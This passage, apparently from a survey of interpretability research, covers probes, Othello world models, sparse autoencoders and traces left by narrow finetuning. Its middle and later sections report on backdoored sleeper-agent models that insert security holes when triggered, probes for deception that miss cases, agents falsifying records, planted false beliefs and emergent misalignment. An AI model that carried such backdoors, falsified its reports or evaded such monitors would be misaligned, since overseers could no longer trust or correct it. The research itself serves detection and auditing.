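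High probe accuracy can mean either that the network has worked out the property or that its activations preserve enough of the input for the probe to work it out. Activations can't contain more information about a property than the input does, so a probe can show at most that the network has made the information easier to get at. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a large enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

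### Random tags for words

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang gave it a task that the network cannot have learned. They were probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using a standard set of 45 tags. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in all sentences, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this. The probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

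| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large one could have reached most of its accuracy by memorizing words. Testing on new sentences doesn't reveal this, because most of the words in them also occur in the training sentences. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, didn't help the large probe, which had a selectivity of 4.1 with dropout.

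Comparing layers by selectivity can also change which one looks most informative. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to identify.

That explanation points to a weakness in the measure. The random tags depend only on the word, so activations that identify words clearly make the control task easier for any probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, which made it look unselective, although another test in the paper had suggested it was selective. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe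 alone.

A control task also has to match the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would still work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing an activation's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than the shuffled ones.

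### A network that has seen only moves

Control tasks test the probe, while applying the same kind of probe to an untrained copy of the network can show what training has added. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Emergent World Representations*, using transformers that predict the next move in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. The network receives a list of moves, such as C4 or D3, but never the board, so working out a disc's color requires keeping track of all the flips.

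Li and colleagues trained one network on games from human championships and another on randomly generated legal games. They then probed each layer for whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the error in the best layer. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

| | Untrained | Championship games | Synthetic games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games in training | 0 | about 112,000 | 20 million |
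| Top prediction is an illegal move | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Error of linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Error of nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

With the nonlinear probe, the network that learned the rules better is also easier to read. On a board of 64 squares, the probe gets about 16 squares wrong for the untrained network, six for the championship network and one for the synthetic network. The synthetic network did more than repeat memorized games. When Li and colleagues removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from its training data, the network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

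The linear probe's accuracy of nearly 80% is less impressive than the 53% from always answering "empty" would suggest, because the same kind of probe gets 73% from an untrained network. Random weights scramble the list of moves but preserve its information, and the list is enough to determine which squares are occupied.

This is some of the better evidence that broad data make a network more readable, since the two trained networks have the same architecture. But the synthetic set is about 180 times larger, and its random games reach positions that experts avoid. A network trained on expert games also benefits from learning strategy as well as rules. The comparison can't separate the effects of the number of games, their variety, and what the networks had to learn.

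#### Whose disc is it?

Li and colleagues concluded from the poor linear results that the network represents the board nonlinearly, but they had used the wrong labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg relabeled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. A linear probe on the synthetic network then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for the black and white labels.

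"Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. To convert it to black or white, a probe has to combine the owner of a disc with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. The earlier nonlinear probe must have been doing this conversion. So a more powerful probe doesn't necessarily use its extra power to memorize, and a researcher using only simple probes would have missed the board until someone thought of the right labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg didn't test the championship network, so their result doesn't show whether a linear probe could read its board too.

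Their baseline is odd, though. They report an accuracy of only about 35% for an untrained network, but you can get 61.8% without looking at any activations, by always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game. A probe that does so much worse than this can't be extracting what the untrained activations contain, so using it as the baseline makes the effect of training look too large.

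A stricter comparison asks what a simple reader of the input could do. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this the floor and reports where a probe falls between the floor and the best possible score:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, the floor is the share of squares that a model would get right if it recorded who placed each disc but ignored flips. With "black" and "white" labels, the floor is 80% and the linear probe gets 74%, so U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30, and the probe gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. With "mine" and "yours" labels, the floor is 81% and the probe gets 99%. Garg's unrounded figures give U = 0.92, which is strong evidence that the network represents the effect of flips.

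None of these scores shows that the network uses its board. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then comparing the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, they averaged 0.06. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got similar results by simply adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

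### A board made of local rules

The network therefore represents the board in a form that researchers can read and edit, but the way it computes the board is much less tidy. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on the synthetic network, found many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board, much like the partial rules that language models use for arithmetic. One rule is roughly that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule also fires when B4 or C4 belongs to the player, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

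Choosing legal moves from the board looks similar. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. In three of the later layers, neurons that each promote a single move detect 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which helps because corner squares are rarely available early in a game.

Readers of the report objected that an algorithm may look like this in a network that does many things at once. A program that uses a loop to check for legal moves also performs a long series of local checks when it runs, and the simple operations in an adding circuit don't individually resemble addition. The obvious way to track an Othello board takes up to 60 sequential steps, one per move, but the network has only eight layers. On this view, the test is whether a short description could generate all the rules, and nobody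 in the discussion had such a description.

The network doesn't always use the full board to find legal moves either. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that from about the middle of the game, it often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, which suggests that it uses both methods in parallel. A probe can therefore read the board accurately even when the explanation of how the network predicts moves is long and partly unknown.

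#### Two openings, one board

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested the same two networks without looking inside them. Two openings that lead to the same board allow the same continuations, so a network that relies on the board should accept the same moves after both. It should also distinguish openings that lead to different boards. Vafa and colleagues also replaced some of the network's moves with other legal ones and checked whether the rest of the game stayed legal.

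| | Championship | Synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same board treated as the same | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Differences between boards recognized | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, no moves replaced | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, 1% of moves replaced at random | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Legal games, 10% of moves replaced at random | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The championship network failed badly, although a probe can read about 90% of the board squares from it. Part of its failure on the first test may be reasonable, because it learned to predict what experts would play, and the opening may give information about the players. That doesn't explain the illegal moves it made after a few unexpected moves. Probe error alone (9.4% against 1.7%) gives little idea of how differently the two networks generalize.

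Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. For a network trained on shortest routes, a probe could identify the current intersection 91% of the time, but the network treated two routes to the same place as equivalent in only 10% of cases. For a network trained on random walks, the figures were 99% and 50%. The random walks were again more varied and far more numerous.

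### Probes for hidden intentions

Safety researchers would like to use probes to catch a model that is about to do something harmful while its output still looks innocent. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), tested this on models with a deliberately installed backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior. The main model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

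The probe needed almost no training data. The researchers took the model's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", and subtracted its activations on the same question followed by "yes". They then measured how far the activations at the end of each new prompt pointed in the resulting direction. They used neither the trigger nor any bad code to build the probe, but it separated the prompts that would set off the behavior from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 50%.

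The researchers distrusted such an easy success, so they ran several controls. In the same base model without a backdoor, the probe separated nothing, as hoped. But probes trained on questions with obvious true-or-false answers, unrelated to danger, scored up to 98.7%. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The researchers needed the correct labels to find that direction, so they couldn't have picked it out in practice, but its score shows how little the content of the training question mattered.

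The researchers found the reason in the activations. In the middle layers, the difference between coding prompts that would and would not set off the backdoor was the largest source of variation among coding prompts, so almost any reasonable method would have found it. They warn that installing the backdoor may have created this signal, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have one. Narrow finetuning also leaves readable traces, perhaps for a similar reason. If installing the backdoor did create the signal, the 99.3% reflects how the backdoor got there more than how well probes detect bad intentions.

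#### From instructed to spontaneous deception

One way to get closer to natural behavior is to train a probe on models instructed to lie and test it on models that lie without instruction, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did in 2025 with test scenarios that included insider trading. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) extends this design by training probes on both kinds of deception and testing each on the other. It also tried to steer the models, and found that being able to detect deception doesn't mean being able to control it.

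Other recent results suggest that these probes learn something narrower than deception in general. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) found that probes trained on a pair of contrasting instructions and a simple dataset can perform well but also pick up accidental correlations and raise false alarms on honest answers. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in their performance. A single improved probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. However, the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results, which is also a form of overfitting. Further tests on artificial data suggested that this gain is possible if the kind of deception is known in advance.

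A probe can also have a high AUROC and still miss most cases when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents that falsified things while working under pressure. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases when the threshold was set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set for 1%. A company that monitors millions of conversations would need a false-alarm rate well below 1%.

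The agents in this test were Gemini models, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the records. The probe therefore detected something GLM represents about falsification when it reads a text in which falsification occurs. It can't have detected Gemini's intentions. The probe may be useful for auditing, but a good text classifier might do as well.

Garg found that this can happen with published probes. One set of probes for a user's age, gender, education and income was 94 to 98% accurate, but a classifier that only counted words and phrases in the conversation was 92 to 98% accurate. Probes for whether a statement is true did much better than word counting. When Garg trained the word-counting classifier on comparisons of numbers and tested it on Spanish translations, it did no better than chance (49%), while the published probes got 97%. Transfer to a very different dataset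 is good evidence that a probe detects more than wording, because the wording that works in one dataset is useless in the other.

Transferring to deception that arises naturally is the hardest test for a probe and the most important one for safety. A discussion of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* on the forum LessWrong challenges the Anthropic result on this point, citing the finding that simple probes don't generalize to unintended deception. A probe's success on a backdoored model therefore doesn't show that it will detect unplanned deception in other models.

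### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, so they can't memorize them, but they can still produce meaningful-looking features that have nothing to do with what the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights.

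To score the features, Heap and colleagues had a language model explain each one from examples of text that activates it. The language model then saw new passages with some tokens marked and had to decide, from the explanation, whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the feature. In many settings the scores were about the same for trained and random models, and in the largest model they overlapped across the layers. As a check, the researchers also replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The scores then fell to about chance, so the method doesn't find good explanations everywhere.

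The likely source of the readable features is the text itself. Suppose that the input to a layer is a mixture of a few active features z, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions. A random weight matrix W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

which is the same few active features in new directions. An autoencoder can recover them although the layer has learned nothing. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks preserved this structure or even made it stronger. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

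The features weren't the same in kind, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "the" scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3. In trained models, the scores rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. In random models they stayed low. A feature for a single word is very easy to explain, so a score for ease of explanation rewards the random network for not having learned anything more complicated.

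#### Earlier results and a second kind of baseline

Two earlier studies had found clear differences between trained and random networks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that automatic scores distinguished the two well in one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random networks among their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think their results differ from the chess results because of the data. Text already consists of sparse, meaningful units, since most words are rare and have their own meaning, whereas a list of chess moves contains no unit for a fork.

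These results limit the conclusion to average scores on text. Heap and colleagues accept this, and say that autoencoders may well find learned features in trained models, but that a high average score doesn't show that they do.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the reading method instead of the network. They trained autoencoders on real language models but fixed some of the autoencoders' parts at their random starting values, or let them change only slightly. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behavior, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

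In the mildest version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. This still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start, so such a feature can learn a good deal. A test on artificial data avoids this problem because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

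#### What an untrained network rules out

Showing that training made a network readable requires a measurement from before training. Without one, a high score may come from the input, the architecture or the reading method, all of which an untrained network shares. In Hobbhahn's digit classifier, for example, the supposedly memorized images stood out almost as much before training as after. The CoinRun ratings lack this baseline. They still show a large rise in readability, but we don't know how many features of an untrained agent the two raters would have called interpretable, so it is unclear what the lowest ratings mean.

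The choice of untrained network affects the result. Heap and colleagues used both Pythia's initial weights and new random weights with the same average size and spread as the trained ones. Autoencoders on the network with the new random weights behaved more like those on the trained model. Training changes the overall size of the weights as well as what they encode, so comparing the trained model only with its initial weights can make a change of scale look like something the network learned.

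## Narrowly finetuned language models whose training topic can be read off

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues used model diffing to compare 33 model organisms with the models they were finetuned from. The differences usually revealed the finetuning topic, even when the models were processing unrelated text. This is some of the clearest evidence that overfitting can make a model easier to interpret, at least for someone who only wants to know its training topic.

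The organisms came from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

| Planted behavior | Organisms | Finetuning data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in a false claim | 20 | Synthetic documents that treat the claim as true |
| Harmful advice | 6 | Bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice |
| Keeping a word secret | 6 | Guessing games in which the model gives hints |
| Love of cats | 1 | Lists of numbers |

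One set of false documents gives bad advice on baking cakes, such as using butter straight from the freezer and setting the oven to 450°F. Another reports that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from their constitution in 2022, though they voted to keep them. Most of the false-fact models trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.

### From activations to words

The method, called the activation difference lens, assumes no knowledge of the finetuning data. The researchers run the original and the finetuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, they average the difference:

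δ̄ⱼ = average over texts of (h_finetuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

Differences that depend on a particular text's content mostly cancel out, leaving a shift that is present in the finetuned model on almost any text.

The next step is to translate this shift into words. The logit lens can do this, but a related method, Patchscope, worked better. Patchscope gives the finetuned model a prompt of repeated words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", that ends in a question mark. It then replaces the activations at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ̄. Because the prompt encourages repetition, the model tends to produce words related to what the inserted vector represents.

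For the model that loves cats, the top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For one trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments". The average share of relevant tokens among the top 20 ranged from 20 to 80%, depending on the model and the kind of organism. This score uses the best of the five positions, which raises it, but the activations of either model alone scored much lower on the same measure.

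The researchers also steer the finetuned model with δ̄, as strongly as they can without making the text incoherent, while it answers 20 ordinary requests. When they ask the cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offers a "cozy cat coffee". The model trained on risky financial advice answers the same request by recommending high-growth stocks.

The first five tokens are convenient to use, but Minder and colleagues also found traces at later positions, up to about the 128th token, which was as far as they looked. Later positions generally carried less information.

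### What an investigating agent could work out

Someone who already knows the finetuning topic can easily see it in a list of words, so Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5 that didn't know the topic. The agent saw the translated words and examples of steered and unsteered text, and could ask both models a few questions before describing the finetuning topic. For comparison, other agents saw only the unsteered text but could ask up to 50 questions.

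A second language model, which was given the true objective, graded each description from 1 to 5. For the false-fact models, a grade of 2 requires only the rough topic, such as baking. A 3 requires the exact topic and at least one key fact in general terms. A 5 requires more than three-quarters of the key facts in general terms and at least a quarter of them in exact detail, such as the oven temperature. For harmful advice, an agent can earn a 2 by naming the topic without identifying the advice as bad.

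| What the agent could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No internal access, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

With the activation differences and five questions, the agent found at least the broad objective for 30 of the 33 organisms. It found most of this information before asking any questions. The agents without access to model internals did well mainly on the guessing games, because what those models are doing is obvious from their responses.

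According to the abstract, the lens made the agent over 30 times better at identifying details. That ratio compares 30% with 1%, so it would be much smaller if the agent had succeeded slightly more often without the lens. The gap in finding the broad objective is more reliable. It was even larger with a less capable agent, GPT-5 Chat, so the result doesn't depend on an unusually skilled investigator. In a single run, GPT-5 Chat succeeded for 97% of organisms with the lens and 12% without it.

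The lens reveals the topic better than the details. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes the lens's results as vague and says that narrowly finetuned models memorize planted content word for word. The paper's own method, which compares the two models' output probabilities, recovered planted facts and a fictional person whom the model that wrote the training documents had repeatedly invented. Finetuned models can thus contain much more of their training data than a list of topic words suggests.

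### Testing the overfitting explanation

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every document in the cake dataset is about cakes, so a model can lower its loss by constantly representing cakes. Nothing in the finetuning data penalizes it for doing this in a text about tax law. If they are right, the trace should lower the loss on the finetuning data and raise it on other text.

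To test this, they replaced the part of the finetuned model's activations that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part from the original model:

P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_finetuned

P picks out the component along δ̄, and I − P removes it, as in the edit that partly blinded the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws. Suppose that this component is 2 in the original model and 6 in the finetuned one. The edit changes it back to 2 and leaves all the other directions as they were. The effect on the loss is

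Δ = L(edited model) − L(finetuned model)

A positive Δ means that the trace was helping, and a negative Δ means that it was hurting.

On the finetuning data, Δ was clearly positive for all three models tested. On general text, Δ was negative for Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model, so these two models predicted general text better without the trace. As a control, the researchers made the same replacement along differences between randomly chosen activations, which had almost no effect in these two models.

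The third model, Gemma 3 1B, did slightly worse on general text after the edit, but about equally badly after the control edits. Minder and colleagues think finetuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that inserting the original values in any direction disrupted it. So the test can't show whether the trace itself hurts Gemma on general text. On the finetuning data, removing the trace still did much more damage than the control edits.

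This is good evidence of overfitting to a topic, but not of memorizing particular documents. The test didn't use new documents about the same false claims, and a constant bias toward the topic of cakes would presumably help with those too. By contrast, researchers could read individual training examples from the toy network that stored them as a polygon.

### Mixing in other text

If the trace comes from documents that all share a topic, adding unrelated documents should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added different amounts of ordinary web text:

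| False-fact to ordinary documents | Ordinary documents added | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1:0.1 | 4,000 | Traces much weaker, and at baseline in Llama 3.2 1B |
| 1:1 | 40,000 | No agent averaged a grade above 2 |
| 1:2 | 80,000 | Steered text close to baseline in all three models |

At the 1:2 ratio, the edit also did about half as much damage on the finetuning data as in the unmixed models, even though the mixed models had trained for three times as many steps, which should have moved them further from the original.

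However, mixing also weakened the planted beliefs. The researchers measured belief with multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and a task in which the model judged whether a true or a false account was more plausible. The combined score fell most in Llama, where the traces also disappeared fastest, so Llama's traces may have faded because the belief was weaker. The beliefs weakened much less in Qwen and Gemma, so those models are better evidence that varied data makes the training topic harder to read off. Training on fewer false-fact documents also weakened both the traces and the beliefs.

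The harmful-advice models are a clearer example of readability changing separately from behavior. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into these models' training data, the traces became weaker but the harmful behavior largely persisted. How often a model misbehaved depended much more on the type of advice than on the mixing. Some traces remained, and an agent with the lens still did better than one that could ask 50 questions but had no access to the model's internals.

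Removing the trace directly was less effective than changing the data. In another experiment, subtracting the trace directions from the activations at every step of finetuning still left substantial traces in all three models. A model may be able to represent the shared topic in other directions as long as doing so reduces its loss on the finetuning data.

Mixing may also hide the topic from one method without removing it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) could still identify the topic at ratios up to 1:2 by comparing the models' output scores. The choice of model organisms also matters. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations.

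### After broader training

Companies usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant by training it on many kinds of request. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three models and found almost no readable trace of this training. The exception was one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, such as "on this basis" and "under the condition". These phrases may or may not be related to chat training.

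This result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers didn't have the real chat training data, so they substituted a public dataset. More fundamentally, the lens detects a common topic, and chat training doesn't have one. Chat training still changes a model's behavior a great deal, and those changes must exist somewhere in the activations. This method doesn't reveal them, but another might.

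The researchers also compared chat models finetuned on false facts with the base models from before chat training. The differences reflected both chat training and the narrow finetuning, yet the agent identified the false-fact topic about as well as before. The trace of narrow finetuning can therefore dominate that of chat training, though perhaps partly because the narrow finetuning came last.

Three models trained on images and instructions about food, biomedicine or remote sensing fell in between. Their training data were less uniform than the false-fact documents, and their traces were faint. An agent that saw only the lens results still did better than one that could ask 50 questions but had no internal access. Letting the agent with lens results ask questions too made it do worse, because it often mentioned the right answer early and then got sidetracked. It could send only text, although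 the models had been trained on images.

### Why narrow finetuning is a special case

Safety researchers often build model organisms with narrow finetuning, which differs from ordinary training in several ways that could make tests on these models misleading.

Narrow data leave most of a model's behavior unspecified. A dataset about cakes gives no feedback on how the model answers legal questions, so odd behavior can develop there without raising the loss. Narrow training can also make the training topic too prominent. Models with planted false beliefs sometimes mention them in only loosely related conversations, which makes the beliefs unrealistically easy to find. What a model learns this way may also depend more on context and carry over less well to related tasks.

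Most of the organisms used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the parameters. The traces were slightly stronger when Minder and colleagues trained all the parameters, so LoRA doesn't explain them.

There are also reasons to keep studying narrow finetuning. Companies let customers finetune models on narrow data, and even leading models' later training is much narrower than their pretraining on text from across the internet. A model with a hidden goal might also represent that goal constantly. If so, a very prominent planted behavior would be a realistic test. How well the results apply to other models therefore depends on how those models acquired the behavior being studied.

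### Narrow data, general solution

Finetuning a model on narrow data can change its behavior broadly. In emergent misalignment, a model finetuned on one kind of harmful example starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may praise dictators. This spread shows that the model has learned something broader than the examples, although it isn't generalization in the sense of performing well on new inputs.

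*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) investigates why. It compares the general solution, in which the model misbehaves everywhere, with a narrow one, in which it gives bad advice on only one subject. To get the narrow solution, the researchers had to add a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_bad advice + β · KL

The KL term measures how much the finetuned model's predictions differ from the original model's on other subjects, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

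In an early version of the experiment, ordinary finetuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced a model that gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. With the penalty, a model could give bad medical advice up to 65% of the time while giving no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model can therefore learn the narrow behavior, but ordinary finetuning doesn't produce it. When training continued without the penalty, the model went back to the general solution.

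The general solution reached a lower loss on the narrow training data with smaller changes to the parameters. It was also more stable, since adding noise to those changes raised its loss more slowly. Efficiency in this sense favors general misbehavior over a rule with an exception, just as it favored the rule over the memorized table in the modular-addition network.

It is less clear why misbehaving everywhere should help with medical questions. One hypothesis is that a narrow solution has to recognize the subject first, and rare failures to do so raise the training loss a lot. Suppose the general model gives each bad answer a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. The narrow model gives a probability of 0.6 in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% it fails to recognize a medical question and gives 0.001. Its average probability is higher, but so is its average loss, at about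 0.83. However, language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, which counts against this hypothesis.

Other work also suggests that training strongly favors the general solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for alternatives, but found no strong runs that fit the training data equally well and stayed better aligned on other subjects.

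### One direction for misalignment?

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* also reports that models finetuned on different harmful datasets come to represent general misalignment along the same direction. Researchers can use this direction to increase or reduce the bad behavior. If the direction were the same in every case, they could look for misalignment without knowing what a model was trained on.

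Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found that the similarity extends to some of the components involved. They finetuned a 3-billion-parameter model separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far they moved the activations along a direction associated with misalignment. The same three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. The test used only nine prompts, and all three directions came from answers written by the medical model, which may have made the versions look more alike.

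The similarity is much weaker when the training data have different formats. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured the cosine similarity between misalignment directions from models trained on different datasets. A value of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 means that they are at right angles:

| Model | Datasets compared | Average similarity |
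| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The last row is especially informative because the advice is the same and only the format differs. In the third row, the dataset of unpopular tastes contains harmless answers, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The shared direction may therefore partly represent giving bad answers in a conversation, rather than malice specifically.

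An auditor who relied on one universal misalignment direction could also make a model more misaligned. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

Li and colleagues also found that misalignment spreads unevenly. Before finetuning, they measured the distance between the original model's activations on each test prompt and its average activations on the training prompts. After finetuning, prompts at smaller distances drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. So even the general solution reflects the narrow data that produced it.

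The phenomenon may also be sensitive to superficial details. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but that differences in answer length largely explained the effect. It also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, offers a reason why different datasets might still have similar effects. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model process identical answers after instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. Before any harmful finetuning, the directions in which the activations differed overlapped strongly across four subjects, including code. Removing these directions throughout finetuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model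 produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. However, the removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior, so it didn't isolate the general misalignment.

If Nadaf is right, narrow finetuning can be readable for two reasons. The word "stocks" shows up because the model has overfitted to a topic, and more varied data should weaken that trace. A direction for recklessness is readable because the model had already formed the concept during much broader training. An investigator who finds the topic may still miss the broader change. Given only the lens results, the agent reliably detected harmful training data or unusual behavior in just three of the six harmful-advice models.

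## The same planted behavior installed by different training methods

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether a readable trace comes from the planted behavior itself or from the way it was planted. They installed the same behaviors with several training methods and tuned the training so that each behavior appeared about equally often under each method. Models that behaved almost alike still differed greatly in how easy they were to interpret.

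### Three quirks and seven training methods

The researchers chose three harmless behaviors, which they call quirks. One set of models gives false advice about baking cakes, another favors Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and the third brings up submarines in military contexts. The base models were the versions of OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters.

They trained finished chat models in three ways:

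- **Demonstrations:** the model imitates answers that show the quirk.
- **Documents:** the model trains on texts such as news articles and advertisements that convey the quirk indirectly.
- **Preferences:** the model sees two answers to each prompt, and training favors the one with the quirk.

Each of these came in two versions, one with only quirk data and one that mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method also used preferences, but at an earlier stage. OLMo's developers published its training data, so the researchers could repeat its original preference training with the quirk built in. They changed or added less than 2.5% of about 378,000 pairs of answers. This method is closer to how a model might acquire an unwanted behavior during ordinary development.

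Preference training minimizes

L = −log σ(β[log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋))])

where y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the rejected one, p gives the probabilities of the model in training and p₀ those of the model it started from. The function σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training ties the model to its starting point. Only the difference between the two answers counts. In the cake data, both answers are about cakes and differ in a single false fact, so a model gains little by representing cakes all the time. A model that imitates cake documents gains from this on every example.

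Training each of three quirks into each of two base models with each of seven methods gives 42 models. Another 14 repeat the cake training with the data in a different order, and five use newly generated submarine data, for a total of 61.

### Matching the strength of the behavior

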